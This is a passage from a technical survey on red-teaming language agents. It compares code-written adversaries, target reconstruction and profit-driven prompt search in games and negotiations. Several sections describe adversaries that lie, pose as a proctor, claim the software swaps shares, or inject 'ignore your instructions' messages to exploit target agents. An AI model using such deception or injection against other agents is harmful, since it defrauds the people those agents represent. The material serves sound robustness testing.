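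Mistakes in the prompt can carry over into the program. The rock-paper-scissors prompt asked for as many wins as possible, but the researchers scored wins minus losses. Suppose a target plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%. Paper wins most often, but it earns only 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 a round, while rock earns 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The best program in the study always plays the move that beats the target's most likely move, so it would choose paper. In the poker prompt, the written rules have the second player put in two chips before the cards are dealt, but the sample game records show one chip from each player. A model can recover from these mistakes only if it gets to revise its program after seeing real scores.

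### Code-Space Response Oracles

Code-Space Response Oracles, a method from Hennes and colleagues, builds on PSRO (policy-space response oracles), a procedure for finding strategies that are hard to beat. PSRO keeps a pool of strategies. In each round, it measures how each strategy does against every other, finds the equilibrium mixture of the pool (the mixture that no strategy in the pool can beat), and adds a best response to that mixture. The best response comes from an "oracle", usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Hennes and colleagues replaced the network with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote strategies as Python code, and ran 20 rounds.

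The idea has been credited to LLM-PSRO, which Yoram Bachrach and others demonstrated in 2025. A language model reads its opponents' full source code and writes several programs, and the best one joins the pool. The model never revises a program after seeing its score, and the demonstration compared the programs only with one another.

A language model can also act as the oracle without writing code. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2-70B choose single actions in games such as all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays whether or not they win. Its version of PSRO repeatedly prompts the model with the opponent's likely actions and adds the model's most common reply to the pool. This is a weak way to find a best response, because the most common reply may not earn the most. Two other algorithms in the paper do simulate the payoffs of the candidate actions.

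A tester with one fixed target needs only the oracle step, with the target in place of the mixture. Hennes and colleagues tried three versions of it:

- **One attempt.** The model writes a program, and the program joins the pool whatever its score.
- **Linear refinement.** If the program loses on average, the model sees the score and tries again, up to ten times. A revision replaces the current program only if it scores higher.
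- **Evolutionary search.** AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs many lines of revision in parallel. Each line samples earlier programs, asks the model to modify them and favours those that score well. Separate subpopulations keep the programs from all becoming alike.

Linear refinement stops as soon as the program breaks even, which is too early for a tester. If the best response would win 0.3 a round from the target, refinement could stop at zero and leave the whole weakness unmeasured. A tester should instead keep revising until the budget runs out.

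### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

For the first test, Hennes and colleagues took 43 hand-written programs from two international rock-paper-scissors competitions. Some are trivial, such as one that always plays rock, while others search for patterns in their opponent's play. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and a player's winnings are its wins minus its losses. The prompts contained evidence about the other programs in the pool, but none about these 43 bots.

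| Oracle | What it saw of the pool | Average winnings | Largest loss to any bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Nothing | 135 | 614 |
| One attempt | Source code | 167 | 221 |
| One attempt | Descriptions | 130 | 67 |
| Linear refinement | Descriptions | 99 | 32 |
| Linear refinement | Source code of the top five | 160 | 38 |
| Evolutionary search | Descriptions | 51 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | Played against it | −109 | 423 |

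Most of the reduction in the largest loss, from 614 to 25, came from providing descriptions of the pool, which brought it down to 67 in a single attempt. Search reduced it further, but the results for linear refinement and evolutionary search are too close to tell which is better, because the evolutionary result has a margin of ±20.

The evolutionary variant also won the least from the bots on average. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so the oracle is rewarded for playing safely against strong programs and gains little from exploiting weak ones. An adversary built for a single fixed target would not face that pressure.

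The largest loss was measured within a pool of 43 bots, so true exploitability could be far higher. A program that uses no random numbers can lose all 1,000 throws to an opponent that runs a copy of it to predict each move, but none of the 43 bots had such a copy.

The program with the best average won 238 a match, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It runs 32 predictors at once. Some look for sequences of up to eight moves, some look for repeating cycles, and some assume that the opponent is predicting the program's own moves. Each predictor gains a point when it is right, all scores shrink by 1.5% per throw, and each predictor's vote is weighted by the fifth power of its score. A predictor that is always right ends up with three times the score of one that is right a third of the time, so its vote counts 3^5 = 243 times as much and it can outvote the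 other 31.

This program needs no description of its target because it learns the target's habits as it plays, but that takes a long match. In a ten-turn negotiation, testers have to put what they know about the target into the program beforehand.

### What the programs won at poker

The second test was Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, played for 100 hands at a time. The pool had only three opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can. The best responses to the last two are easy to work out. Against the caller, the best response raises only when it is more likely to win than lose, which earns an average of 2.8 chips with a king, 1.2 with a queen and 0.4 with a jack, or about 147 chips over 100 hands. Against the folder, raising at the first opportunity wins one chip every hand, or 100 chips over 100 hands.

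| Player | Against near-equilibrium | Against always calling | Against always folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each | about 0 | 147 | 100 |
| Evolutionary search | −4 | 110 | 42 |
| Linear refinement | −10 | 84 | 57 |
| One attempt | −20 | 100 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning | −58 | 58 | 41 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 0 | 62 | 57 |

Against the caller, the evolved strategies won 110, compared with 62 for the near-equilibrium strategy, which plays the same way against every opponent. But against the folder, they won less than the near-equilibrium strategy did, and less than half of the available winnings.

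The best single program did much better than these averages. It averaged 77.8 over the three opponents, and its other scores imply that it lost about 9 to the near-equilibrium strategy. It must therefore have won about 242 of the 247 chips available from the other two. It counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each situation, and uses the counts to estimate

value of a raise = P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × (chance of winning × final pot − cost of the raise)

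The program raises with any card against the folder, where P(fold) approaches 1, and only with strong cards against the caller, where P(fold) approaches 0. A developer could read the weakness directly from these counts.

The comments in such a program are less reliable than its code. Those at the top of this one describe a strategy reduced to a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the program has no such parameter. The description is probably left over from an earlier version, since evolutionary search edits a few lines at a time and keeps the rest.

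### Specialists and noisy scores

Li and colleagues' study of evolving programs used a harder game, maritime capture-the-flag with three boats on each side. They had failed to beat hand-written strategies with reinforcement learning, so they had a language model rewrite the hand-written code, 500 to 1,700 lines at a time, over 400 rounds. Their system adds each new champion to the opponents that later programs must beat, and doubles the weight of the opponent that is hardest for that champion to beat.

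When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, they won 74% of games against five opponents they had trained against and 62% against five new ones. Programs from ShinkaEvolve, an existing system that keeps its opponents fixed, won 78% and 34%. Li and colleagues count the drop to 34% as overfitting, which is the right reading for a competition. For a tester, the relevant figure is the 78%, because the target is one of the opponents the program trained against.

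Their scores from three games per opponent barely predicted their scores from 20 to 40 games. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a single trial without the longer evaluations, the final score was 0.39, compared with 0.52 with them.

Progress was also uneven. In one run the best program's score stayed at 0.38 until round 200, then jumped to 0.62 in a single step. In other runs the jumps came as early as round 80 or as late as round 370, so a tester who stops at the first plateau may miss a large improvement. The jumps can come from new kinds of code. One evolved program, for instance, simulates 23 possible headings for the next second and a half before choosing one, which none of the starting programs did.

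### Reconstructing a target from its play

When the target is a language agent, the model writing the exploiting strategy has no source code to read and must work from records of the agent's games. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this when the target is a hidden program. It used 75 target programs from five games, including poker, a snake game and a tank battle. Language models had written all the programs for earlier competitions, and the longest had over 400 lines.

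A run has five rounds. In each, the model receives records of the target playing 20 opponents and has 30 steps to analyse them and edit its reconstruction. It may also write up to five probes, which are opponents designed to push the target into revealing situations. One model, for example, wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to show how the target behaves late in the game.

To score a reconstruction, the researchers put it in the situations that the target faced in other games and compare the two programs' moves. Each pair of moves gets a distance between 0 and 1. In poker, raising by 90 chips when the target raised by 100 is a small error and folding is a large one. The reported figure is

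share of distance closed = 1 − (lowest average distance in any round) / (distance of a simple starter program)

Across twelve models, the share ranged from 34% for GPT-OSS-120B to 72% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 reached 83% at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's own coding tool, so the software around the model matters too. These figures slightly overstate performance because they use each run's best round. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the reconstructions ended up worse than they had been earlier.

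Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without probing. Probing reduced the distance in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but by only 0.013 on average. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by 0.052, while weaker models often submitted probes that did nothing or crashed. So a tester with only transcripts can still learn a good deal about this kind of target.

Replacing the raw game records with written descriptions raised GPT-5's average distance from 0.16 to 0.17 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.23 to 0.35. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, descriptions had worked better than source code for a single attempt. The two results are compatible because a summary of a program's code can state its rule exactly, while a summary of its games omits most of the evidence for the rule.

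The scoring would need to change for a language agent, which may choose differently each time it faces the same situation. Suppose a target raises 70% of the time and calls 30%. A perfect copy that samples its moves with the same probabilities disagrees with the target in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A crude copy that always raises disagrees in 30%, so it gets a better score. Scoring the probability that the reconstruction assigns to each actual move would fix this.

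### Beating the target with a reconstruction

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the reconstructions helped language models write counter-strategies. Five models wrote counter-strategies against 20 of the targets over five rounds, with 30 games per round. Each model worked under three conditions: with the rules alone, the reconstructed code, and the target's true source code.

All five models won least often with the rules alone, more often with the reconstruction and most often with the true code. The differences were small for GPT-5 because it found good counter-strategies from the results of its own games. By the fifth round, knowing the source code gave it almost no advantage. The weaker models hardly improved on their own, so their advantage from the code lasted.

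The 20 targets were the ones the models had reconstructed most accurately, so the average target would probably yield a smaller gain. But the prompt told the models that a robust program would do better than a fragile exploit. A tester wants an exploit, even a fragile one, and might get a larger gain by asking for it. The number of runs is unclear, because the main text gives 540, an appendix gives 720, and the design as described would need 900.

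Rahmani and colleagues also report that information helped models most against the targets they had done worst against without it, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.66 for the reconstructed code. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain is the informed win rate minus the blind one, so bad luck in the blind games lowers the blind win rate and raises the gain. If information raised the win rate equally against every target on average, and the two win rates had equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the blind win rate and the gain would be −√((1 − 0.5) / 2) = −0.5, which is similar to the reported values.

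### Programs against language agents

All the opponents so far were programs, except the two simple poker players, which each followed a single fixed rule. Some evidence comes from experiments with language agents, but people wrote the attacking programs in those experiments and did not tailor them to any particular agent.

Hennes and colleagues had four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 play the 43 bots by continuing a written record of the moves. The model predicted the bot's next move, and the agent played the move that beats it. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, won by an average of 193 points a match across all the bots but lost to one of them by an average of 67. The 1-billion-parameter version lost to another by an average of 141. The average against each bot covers 16 matches of 1,000 throws and has a standard error of about 6.5 from chance, so both losses are too large to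 be just the unluckiest of 43 results. Because the value of the game is zero, the measured exploitability is about 0.07 points a throw for the larger model and 0.14 for the smaller one.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues tested more capable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B each played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, with the full history of the match in every prompt. Seven bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. The other eight adapt by counting patterns in the opponent's moves and playing whatever beats the predicted next move. The most complex one tracks how the opponent changes its move after each combination of the last result and the last change, using only 27 counters.

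A player who chooses at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, wins a third of the rounds on average against any opponent. GPT-OSS-120B won less than a third against the two hardest adaptive bots, as did the human players in an earlier experiment with the same bots. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won slightly more than a third. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The bots were probably exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, since they play to win each round and the model's win rate fell below the one-third that random moves would give. The low win rate does not quite prove that the model was losing, because many of the other rounds could have been ties. A tester would also need the number of losses.

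The results for the stronger models show only that these bots could not beat them. Adaptive bots are predictable, and an opponent that works out what they count can beat them. A written adversary can limit its losses by switching to random moves once it falls behind, since random moves lose nothing on average in this game.

Wang and colleagues also did something close to reconstruction when they used AlphaEvolve to find short programs that predict each player's next move. They scored each program by the probability it gave to the moves the player actually made. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that probability averaged 0.49 (geometric mean), compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The program for GPT-OSS-120B tracks how often the opponent has played each move, forecasts the opponent's next move, and favours the move that would beat it. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 also track which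 move tends to follow which.

The researchers wanted to compare models with people, but a tester could use such a program to plan an attack. Suppose a target always plays the move that beats its opponent's most common one. If the adversary has mostly played rock, the target plays paper, so the adversary should play scissors. Once scissors becomes the adversary's most common move, the target switches to rock, and the adversary should switch to paper. An adversary that chooses its moves this way wins every round in which it has a single most common move.

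GPT-OSS-120B shows this tendency only weakly, so the rule would win less against it, and possibly nothing. Wang and colleagues fitted their programs to games against 15 specific bots, and a model may play differently against an opponent that behaves in a new way. The tester would then have to record the first games against the new adversary, refit the prediction and revise the attack.

### Code for the offers, a model for the words

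Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, but a program cannot haggle with a language agent unless something writes its messages. One solution is to let code choose the offers and have a language model word them:

1. Software reads the target's last message and extracts any offer, acceptance or refusal.
2. The code strategy takes the history of offers and its own private information, and returns a new offer.
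3. A language model writes a message that makes this offer.
4. Software checks that the message names the right price and sends it to the target.

The writing model can then improve the code from scores as before. Suppose the target sells a lamp that is worth 70 to the adversary. There are three rounds, and no deal is worth nothing. Past games suggest that the target accepts offers with these probabilities, whatever the earlier offers were:

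| Round | Accepts 40 | Accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A program can find the best plan by working backwards from the last round. In that round, offering 40 earns 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average and offering 50 earns 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it should offer 50. In round 2, offering 40 earns 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 18 = 20.4, while offering 50 earns 19. In round 1, offering 40 earns 21.4 and offering 50 earns 20.2. The best plan is therefore to offer 40 twice and then 50, which earns 21.4 on average, compared with 19.4 for offering 50 every time.

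The exploit here depends on timing, since the target gives in more readily near the deadline. Code is well suited to finding weaknesses like this, as well as fixed patterns of concession and mistakes in arithmetic. Because the code is separate from the words, the tester can also replace every message with one that states only the price. If the adversary still wins as much, the weakness is in how the target handles numbers.

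Code that chooses only prices cannot exploit a target's weakness for particular words. Suppose the target would accept 40 in the last round with probability 0.9 if the buyer claimed to have a rival offer. The best plan would then include that claim and earn 27.8, so the restriction gap would be at least 6.4.

The tester can narrow the gap by having the code return a tactic with each price, such as "mention a rival offer" or "appeal to fairness". But somebody then has to think of the right tactic to include, as with the menus of Gemp and colleagues. A sensible menu might include "claim to hold the winning hand", but it would probably omit the lie that beat GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game, where the attacker that Piche and colleagues trained misstated the rules of rock, paper, scissors.

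The hybrid can also miss information that the target reveals, such as the bargaining positions that agents disclosed under prompt injection in the negotiation competition. If the software extracts only offers and acceptances, a seller's disclosed lowest price never reaches the code, which continues as if the price were still secret. Adding a field for this information is easy once somebody notices the leak in a transcript. A tester should therefore read the conversations as well as the scores, and give the writing model some full conversations when it revises the program.

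## What should the adversary maximise, and which exploits should count?

All three methods build an adversary by raising a score, so the tester has to choose the score. Maximising the adversary's payoff is the same as minimising the target's in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game the two goals can produce quite different adversaries.

Suppose two players have ten turns to divide 100 points, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The target asks for an even split at first but gives way to anyone who holds out, and by the last turn it accepts any offer that leaves it at least 10 points.

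| Opponent | What it does | Opponent's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | Agrees to an even split | 50 | 50 |
| Profit-seeker | Holds out, then offers 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Spoiler | Refuses every deal | 0 | 0 |

The spoiler lowers the target's payoff more than the profit-seeker does. But by refusing every deal, it would reduce any target's payoff to zero, even a perfect negotiator's, so a tester who used it would give every target the same score.

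Only the profit-seeking adversary is a best response, because an adversary that refuses every deal earns 90 points less. A profit-seeking adversary can also end up cooperating, as the attackers did when they faced agents that retaliate.

Some real opponents want talks to fail, and the tester can represent them by changing the payoffs. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six language agents negotiate over a building project with 720 possible deals. A greedy agent had to maximise its own score while still aiming for agreement. A saboteur could get at most 100 points from a deal but received more if the talks collapsed, so sabotage maximised its score.

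### When spoiling hides the weakness

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) encountered the spoiler problem with neural networks. In one of their games, two players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour. An adversary trained only to minimise its partner's score collected no coins, so every network they tested scored zero.

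Their remedy is to allow only adversary policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. In a cooking game, a network scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary found this way. The network relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved counterclockwise. This is a real weakness because a sensible partner might also move counterclockwise.

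However, this condition is too weak for bargaining. Against a partner that never agrees to anything, every policy earns zero, so refusing every deal is as good a response as any other and the spoiler meets the condition. Another of their objectives is to find an adversary with which some other player does well but the target does badly. This would exclude the spoiler, because nobody does well with it. In the coin game, a network trained by self-play scored 0.96 against an adversary that met the best-response condition, but only 0.16 against one trained on this other objective.

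Some evidence suggests that adversaries win more often when they are also trained to reduce the victim's reward. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to beat others at the video game StarCraft II. Adversaries that maximised their own reward won 31% of matches, while those that maximised their own reward minus the victim's won 98%. The training reward included intermediate rewards that a player could collect without hurting the opponent, so subtracting the victim's reward brought the training objective closer to winning, which was what the researchers measured.

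In a negotiation over money, the adversary's payoff is already what the tester wants to measure, and subtracting the target's payoff would distort it. Suppose an adversary can choose between a deal worth 60 to itself and 50 to the target, and a deal worth 55 to itself and 0 to the target. If it maximises the difference, it picks the second deal, which costs it 5 and the target 50.

### A reference point for the loss

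The profit-seeker in the example leaves the target with 10 points. To say how much the target lost, the tester has to compare this with something:

| Reference point | Target's payoff there | Loss to the profit-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | None |
| Ordinary opponent | 50 | 40 |
| Best policy against a profit-seeker | Nearly 100 | Nearly 90 |

The no-deal payoff is the least controversial baseline for counting exploits. A target that ends up below it would have done better to walk away, whoever the opponent was. But a target can stay above it and still give away most of the surplus.

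The even split is also the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) use it as a descriptive baseline for language agents. They point out that it assumes complete information and is not the equilibrium of their game.

The last row makes sense because a target that firmly refused anything below 99 would get 99 from an adversary that prefers 1 point to nothing. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) uses this kind of comparison for general-sum games. It measures a strategy's payoff against a selfish best response and compares it with an upper bound, the most that any strategy can earn against such a response. The bound is too demanding for a negotiator, because two players who both insist on 99 get nothing.

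*SUB-PLAY* (2024), which attacks teams of neural networks, lets the tester measure either how far the victim falls short of an equilibrium policy or how much the adversary gains over its initial policy. For bargaining agents, it makes sense to report both the adversary's profit and the target's payoff, and to compare the target's payoff with what it would get from no deal and from an ordinary opponent.

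### Searching for profit in four economic games

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues used the profit objective and searched over prompts without training any weights. GPT-5.2 played the adversary against six target models in games of up to ten turns, where players could send free-form messages along with their formal moves.

The search ran for five rounds, with three new variants of each surviving prompt and at most four survivors per round, so it tried at most 60 prompts per target and game. Profit was the only feedback, and no judge labelled messages as attacks. The published pseudocode appears to discard the parent prompts each round, so the search can lose its best prompt. The researchers then played 20 games with the original prompt and 20 with the optimised one. These are the ranges of average profit across the six targets:

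| Game | Set-up | Original adversary | Optimised adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | Divide 100, with a cost of 30 to each player if they agree | 20 to 22 | 39 to 65 |
| Bilateral trade | Buyer values a day's use of a processor at 80, seller's cost is 40 | 18 to 29 | 37 to 60 |
| Public project | Costs 100 in total, worth 70 to each player | 15 to 21 | 30 to 70 |
| First-price auction | Item worth 30 to each bidder, winner pays its own bid | 4 to 14 | 17 to 29 |

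In the first three games, a deal leaves at most 40 for the two players to share. An adversary that averages more than 40 has therefore pushed the target below its no-deal payoff of zero. This happened to five of the six targets in ultimatum bargaining and to five in bilateral trade. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, giving up 95 of the 100 points in ultimatum bargaining and paying the full 100 for a public project that was worth 70 to it.

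Measured only by the adversary's average payoff, GPT-5.2 was the most robust target in ultimatum bargaining, holding its adversary to 39.1, but it averaged −13.1 itself. The two payoffs add up to 40 when there is a deal and 0 when there is none, so an average total of 26 means that 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. In those 13, the adversary earned about 60 and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models, which agreed every time, but the deals it accepted were worse than those accepted by Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5.

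The auction needs a different reference point because a losing bidder pays nothing and so makes no loss. Wang and colleagues treat a profit of 25 or more as a sign of exploitation, since the adversary has then paid 5 or less for an item worth 30 to both bidders. The adversary's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 29.15.

The researchers sorted the adversaries' messages into 21 clusters. Some contain ordinary haggling, such as opening with a low offer or asking for the seller's lowest price, and others contain lies. One adversary suggested that both sides bid around 15 and then bid 20. Another proposed a 95 to 5 split in its own favour and claimed that the software displayed the two shares the wrong way round. In the auction, an adversary posed as a proctor and announced that any bid above 3 would count as zero.

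Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversaries did not rely mainly on prompt injection, but their own examples make this doubtful. In the sample messages for six of the 21 clusters, the adversary tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, its strategy or its pricing rules, and an auction cluster also has prompt injection in its label. How much the adversaries relied on injection depends on whether a fake notice from a proctor counts as injection.

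They also tried to repair the target models by giving each one the transcripts of its most damaging games, having it write a short list of lessons, and putting the list at the start of its prompt. Against the same adversary, the targets' average payoffs in ultimatum bargaining had ranged from −25 to −2.4 before the repair. Afterwards they ranged from 1.6 to 9.3, still less than half of the 20 points that an even split would have brought. According to the paper, preliminary tests with newly optimised adversaries also went well in most settings, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of repair.

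### Why distance from equilibrium is not exploitability

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* instead compares agents' results with the calculated equilibria of auctions, markets and public goods games. It also tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much, gave in to strategic pressure, were swayed by opening numbers, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

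Games against adversarial opponents are direct evidence of exploitability because they show how much an opponent won from the agent. A deviation from equilibrium is weaker evidence. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exploitable agent must deviate from equilibrium, but the size of the deviation does not determine how much the agent can lose. In a general-sum game, an agent can do badly even if it plays an equilibrium strategy.

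The 90–10 split in the example is an equilibrium outcome. If the adversary really will not accept less than 90, the target cannot do better than take 10, and the adversary cannot get more than 90. The pair's NashConv is therefore zero, even though the target gets only a tenth of the surplus. A target that refused anything below 50 would be much harder to exploit, but it would be turning down offers that are better than nothing, which many equilibrium models rule out.

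An agent can also profit while deviating from what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain with copies of themselves when only one side knew the other's price limit. With all five models, the uninformed side got more of the surplus, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. An uninformed GPT-5.5 seller took 67%. The uninformed agents opened with more extreme offers and the informed ones conceded more. The informed agents used their knowledge badly, but these results don't measure how much an adversary could win from either side, because nobody had optimised the opponents to exploit them.

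*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, provides a more useful count. It compares agents with an equilibrium in which rational players agree within two rounds, and separately examines how reliably they avoid contracts that no rational player would sign. Signing such a contract is evidence of a flaw even if the equilibrium model does not fit the game.

### Which wins should count

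A search for profit keeps any tactic that pays, including some that have little to do with strategy:

| Kind of exploit | Example | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Better bargaining | Holding out until the deadline | The target's bargaining |
| Lies the rules permit | Inventing a rival offer | The target's judgement of claims |
| Prompt injection | A fake system notice ordering the target to accept | The target's handling of instructions |
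| Malformed output | A refusal that the software cannot read | The target's model or scaffold, or the test software |
| Flaws in the scoring code | Adding new terms while accepting an offer | The test software |

The argument for counting every exploit is that a deployed agent will face all of them. Its owner loses the same money whether an opponent bargained well or inserted a fake instruction, and the negotiation competition entry that used injection to extract private positions shows that people will try such tactics. A tester who excludes a tactic may miss the largest loss.

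The boundaries are also hard to draw. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) observes that research on prompt injection usually treats the attack as an instruction to the agent. By that definition, the claim that the software swaps the two shares is only a lie, because it contains no instruction, while an order to accept the same split is an injection. Either may lead the target to accept 5 points out of 100.

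Separating the categories is useful because an agent can resist one and still be vulnerable to another. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this in a simulated market where agents bought meals and building work for customers. Businesses separately tried fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and weaker and stronger forms of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the psychological tactics, but under strong injection the manipulative restaurants received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. GPT-4o often sent every payment to the business that used injection.

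In some conditions, however, Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal it received. An honest business could exploit that by replying quickly. A single score would combine excellent resistance to lies with a failure to compare offers, so the developer could not tell from it what to fix. These models are now at least a year old, but newer ones could show the same combination.

Some targets may lose to better bargainers because they are weaker negotiators overall, rather than because of a specific fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* and found that more capable agents extract more from weaker ones. Other losses have a narrower cause. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but failed to use that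 knowledge, so opening offers largely determined the final deal.

### Reporting exploits by category

Labelling the messages of one unrestricted adversary is a poor way to measure each category. If injection wins the most, the search has little reason to develop good bargaining, so the transcripts will contain little of it even if the target is easy to out-bargain. The tester should instead build several adversaries, each with more freedom than the last. For a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer who values the item at 80, the results might look like this:

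| What the adversary may do | Adversary's profit | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent, not optimised | 20 | 20 |
| Choose prices only | 26 | 14 |
| Also make honest arguments | 29 | 11 |
| Also lie | 36 | 4 |
| Also use prompt injection | 55 | −15 |

The differences between rows depend on the order in which the tester allows each kind of exploit. If the tester had allowed injection before lies, lies might have added nothing, so it is safer to report the cumulative figures than to say that injection caused 19 points of the loss. A wider strategy class never lowers the best possible profit. If a search with lies earned only 24, it must have missed a better strategy, and the tester should still report the 29 earned without lies for that row.

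Restricting an adversary to prices is easy, because software can write all its messages from a template, but separating lies from honest arguments requires a judge. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which saw both sides' true limits and rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest. A second model ranked the experiments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but its absolute scores differed, so the same cut-off could admit different messages under different judges. The search will tend to find lies that the judge misses, so the tester should read the most profitable transcripts and, where possible, replay the game without the suspicious sentence to see whether the target still gives in.

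Dropping games with malformed output can distort the results. Wang and colleagues exclude games in which a player's output is not a valid move, because they study strategic play. Suppose an adversary demands that the target reply with a single number. In 10 games out of 100, the target accepts a deal that earns the adversary 60, and in the other 90 it tries to refuse but breaks the format. The adversary averages 60 if the malformed games are dropped, but only 6 if they count as refusals worth 0. The tester should report how often output is malformed and score those games as the deployed software would, since a system that treats an unreadable reply as acceptance has a serious flaw.

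Testers should list flaws in the scoring code separately, along with disputable cases such as the scoring quirk that adversaries exploited in Go. If the flaw is only in the test software, the tester should fix it and rerun the search, because an adversary that relied on it may never have searched for other exploits. If the deployed system runs the same code, real opponents can use the flaw too, so the winnings from it belong in the total.

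## How do the three methods compare in cost and coverage?

If the target and the adversary alternate in a ten-turn negotiation, each writes five messages, so every game requires five calls to the target, whichever method was used to build the adversary. The methods differ in how many games they need and in how much computation the adversary uses for its own moves.

The budget below uses these assumptions:

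- A call to a hosted model during play costs 1 cent, for either side.
- A call that writes or revises a prompt or a program costs 10 cents.
- An H100 processor costs $3 an hour to rent.
- Each candidate prompt or program plays 20 games against the target.

These are round figures, but reported costs suggest that the first two are of the right order of magnitude. Piche and colleagues paid about $300 for GPT-5 nano's side of one training run. Their attacker began to win after about 150 updates, with 64 games per update and 20 calls per game, so the run used at least 192,000 calls. Each call to this small model therefore cost at most 0.16 cents. Rahmani and colleagues report average costs of $0.06 to $13 per run for language models that reconstructed hidden programs in at most 150 steps, so the most expensive model cost at least about 9 cents a step.

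| Method | Games to find an exploit | Calls to the target | Adversary's own computation | Cost of finding | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 1,200 | 6,000 ($60) | 6,000 messages, 60 rewrites ($66) | $126 | 1 to 2 |
| Message search | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | 1 to 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28,800 | 144,000 ($1,440) | 168 H100-hours ($504) | $1,944 | 5 to 10 |
| Code strategy | 1,200 | 6,000 ($60) | 6,000 messages, 50 programs ($65) | $125 | 2 to 4 |

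The prompt search follows the settings of Wang and colleagues, which allow at most 60 prompts. The code strategy starts with 200 recorded games against an ordinary opponent and then tries 50 programs, using a language model to word their offers. Reinforcement learning gets three runs of 150 updates, because a single run can fail. Each run is assumed to take the 56 H100-hours that Piche and colleagues report, which is probably an overestimate because their games were four times as long.

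The working days are guesses that cover building the software, fixing it and reading transcripts. If a day of skilled work costs $1,000, one day costs more than the whole bill for prompt search, so a tester who already has working software for one method has a good reason to start with it.

Reinforcement learning costs about 15 times as much as the two cheaper searches here, and the ratio depends mostly on the price of each call to the target. If a call costs 10 cents, prompt search costs $666 and reinforcement learning $14,904. If the target runs on the tester's own hardware for a tenth of a cent per call, they cost $72 and $648. Reinforcement learning also costs less when the target is easy to fool. The attacker that beat GPT-OSS-120B needed only about 50 updates, and one run of that length would cost about $216 in the example, but the tester does not know in advance where to stop.

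Twenty games per candidate is also a small number. Playing 100 would raise the cost of the prompt search to $606, still less than a third of the cost of the three training runs.

For the code strategy, a reconstruction of the target can replace some of the trial games. The costs Rahmani and colleagues report exclude the target's moves, because their targets were programs. Their learners watched the target play 20 opponents in each of five rounds, and those 100 games would add about $10 at the assumed prices if the target were a language agent. A more expensive reconstructing model did not always produce a better copy. GPT-5 closed 72% of the distance to the target's behaviour at $1 to $3 per run, and GPT-5.5 did no better in the same software at $7 to $13. Gemma 4 31B closed about half of the distance for six cents.

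### Finding an exploit and using it again

Every adversary has to play fresh games, and a developer may want to rerun it for months. The cost of a further game does not follow the cost of finding the exploit:

| Adversary | Cost per further game | Cost of 1,000 fresh games |
|---|---|---|
| Searched prompt | 10 cents | $100 |
| Message search with five drafts per turn | $1.35 | $1,350 |
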